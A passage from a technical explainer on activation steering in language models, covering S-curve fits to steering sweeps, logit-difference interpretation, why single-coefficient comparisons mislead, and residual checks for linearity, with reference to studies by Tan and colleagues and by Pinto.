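The final step is to measure how far ordinary text moves activations along the joy direction. If the most joyful texts correspond to α = 7 on this prompt, the logits are linear over the normal range, and the reversal occurs only at activations that text rarely or never produces. If those texts reach α = 18, the later layers probably respond nonlinearly to joy in ordinary use. Even in the first case, the readout is linear only if the slope is the same on other prompts.

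### Fitting an S-curve

Researchers often summarize a sweep by fitting an S-curve to the probability or to the share of outputs that show the attribute:

y(α) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−k(α − m)))

The floor and ceiling are the values the curve approaches at either end. The midpoint m is the coefficient α at which the curve is halfway between them. The slope parameter k sets how sharply the curve rises, and the slope at the midpoint is k(ceiling − floor)/4.

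If there are two candidate tokens and their logit difference is D(0) + sα, the probability curve has a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1, steepness k = s, and midpoint m = −D(0)/s. Changing the prompt's baseline D(0), as the added examples did in the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, therefore moves m but not k.

This interpretation requires the two tokens to hold nearly all the probability. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), another version of the paper by Tan and colleagues, reports that the two highest logits on its multiple-choice prompts consistently belonged to the answer letters A and B. In open-ended text, a ceiling below 1 may just mean that the push also raises a competing token's logit.

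A measurement at one coefficient can't show which feature of the curve has changed. Suppose that steering in one setting gives a curve with m = 4, k = 1 and a ceiling of 1. In a second setting, the probability at α = 4 is only half as high. Either of these curves would fit:

| α | First setting | Second setting, if the ceiling is halved | Second setting, if the midpoint moves to 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
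| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

A stronger push can recover almost all of the loss if the midpoint has shifted, but not if the ceiling is lower. Measuring at α = 8 as well would distinguish the two cases.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents that use tools. In all five cases tested, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others, so a test at a single coefficient could have shown either effect to be larger. Pinto also fitted whole curves, but the family of curves chosen in advance fitted best in only one of the five cases. The estimated displacement between midpoints varied up to threefold depending on the family, though its direction was more stable. Pinto measured generated behaviour, not logits, so these curves also include the effects of generating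 many tokens and judging the result.

A sweep that stops early leaves even a correct family poorly determined. Well below the midpoint, and with a floor of 0, the formula is approximately

y(α) ≈ ceiling × exp(k(α − m))

Halving the ceiling and lowering the midpoint m by 0.69/k gives approximately the same curve. With steepness k = 1, a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint of 4 give probabilities of 0.018 at α = 0 and 0.047 at α = 1. A ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 3.31 give 0.018 and 0.045. Data from this range can't determine the ceiling, however small the fitting error is.

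When the logits are available, a better test is to fit a straight line to the logit difference and plot the residuals. Residuals that scatter around zero are consistent with a linear response, while a run of positive residuals followed by a run of negative ones shows where the curve bends. A stricter test is to fit the line to the middle of the sweep and use it to predict the ends.
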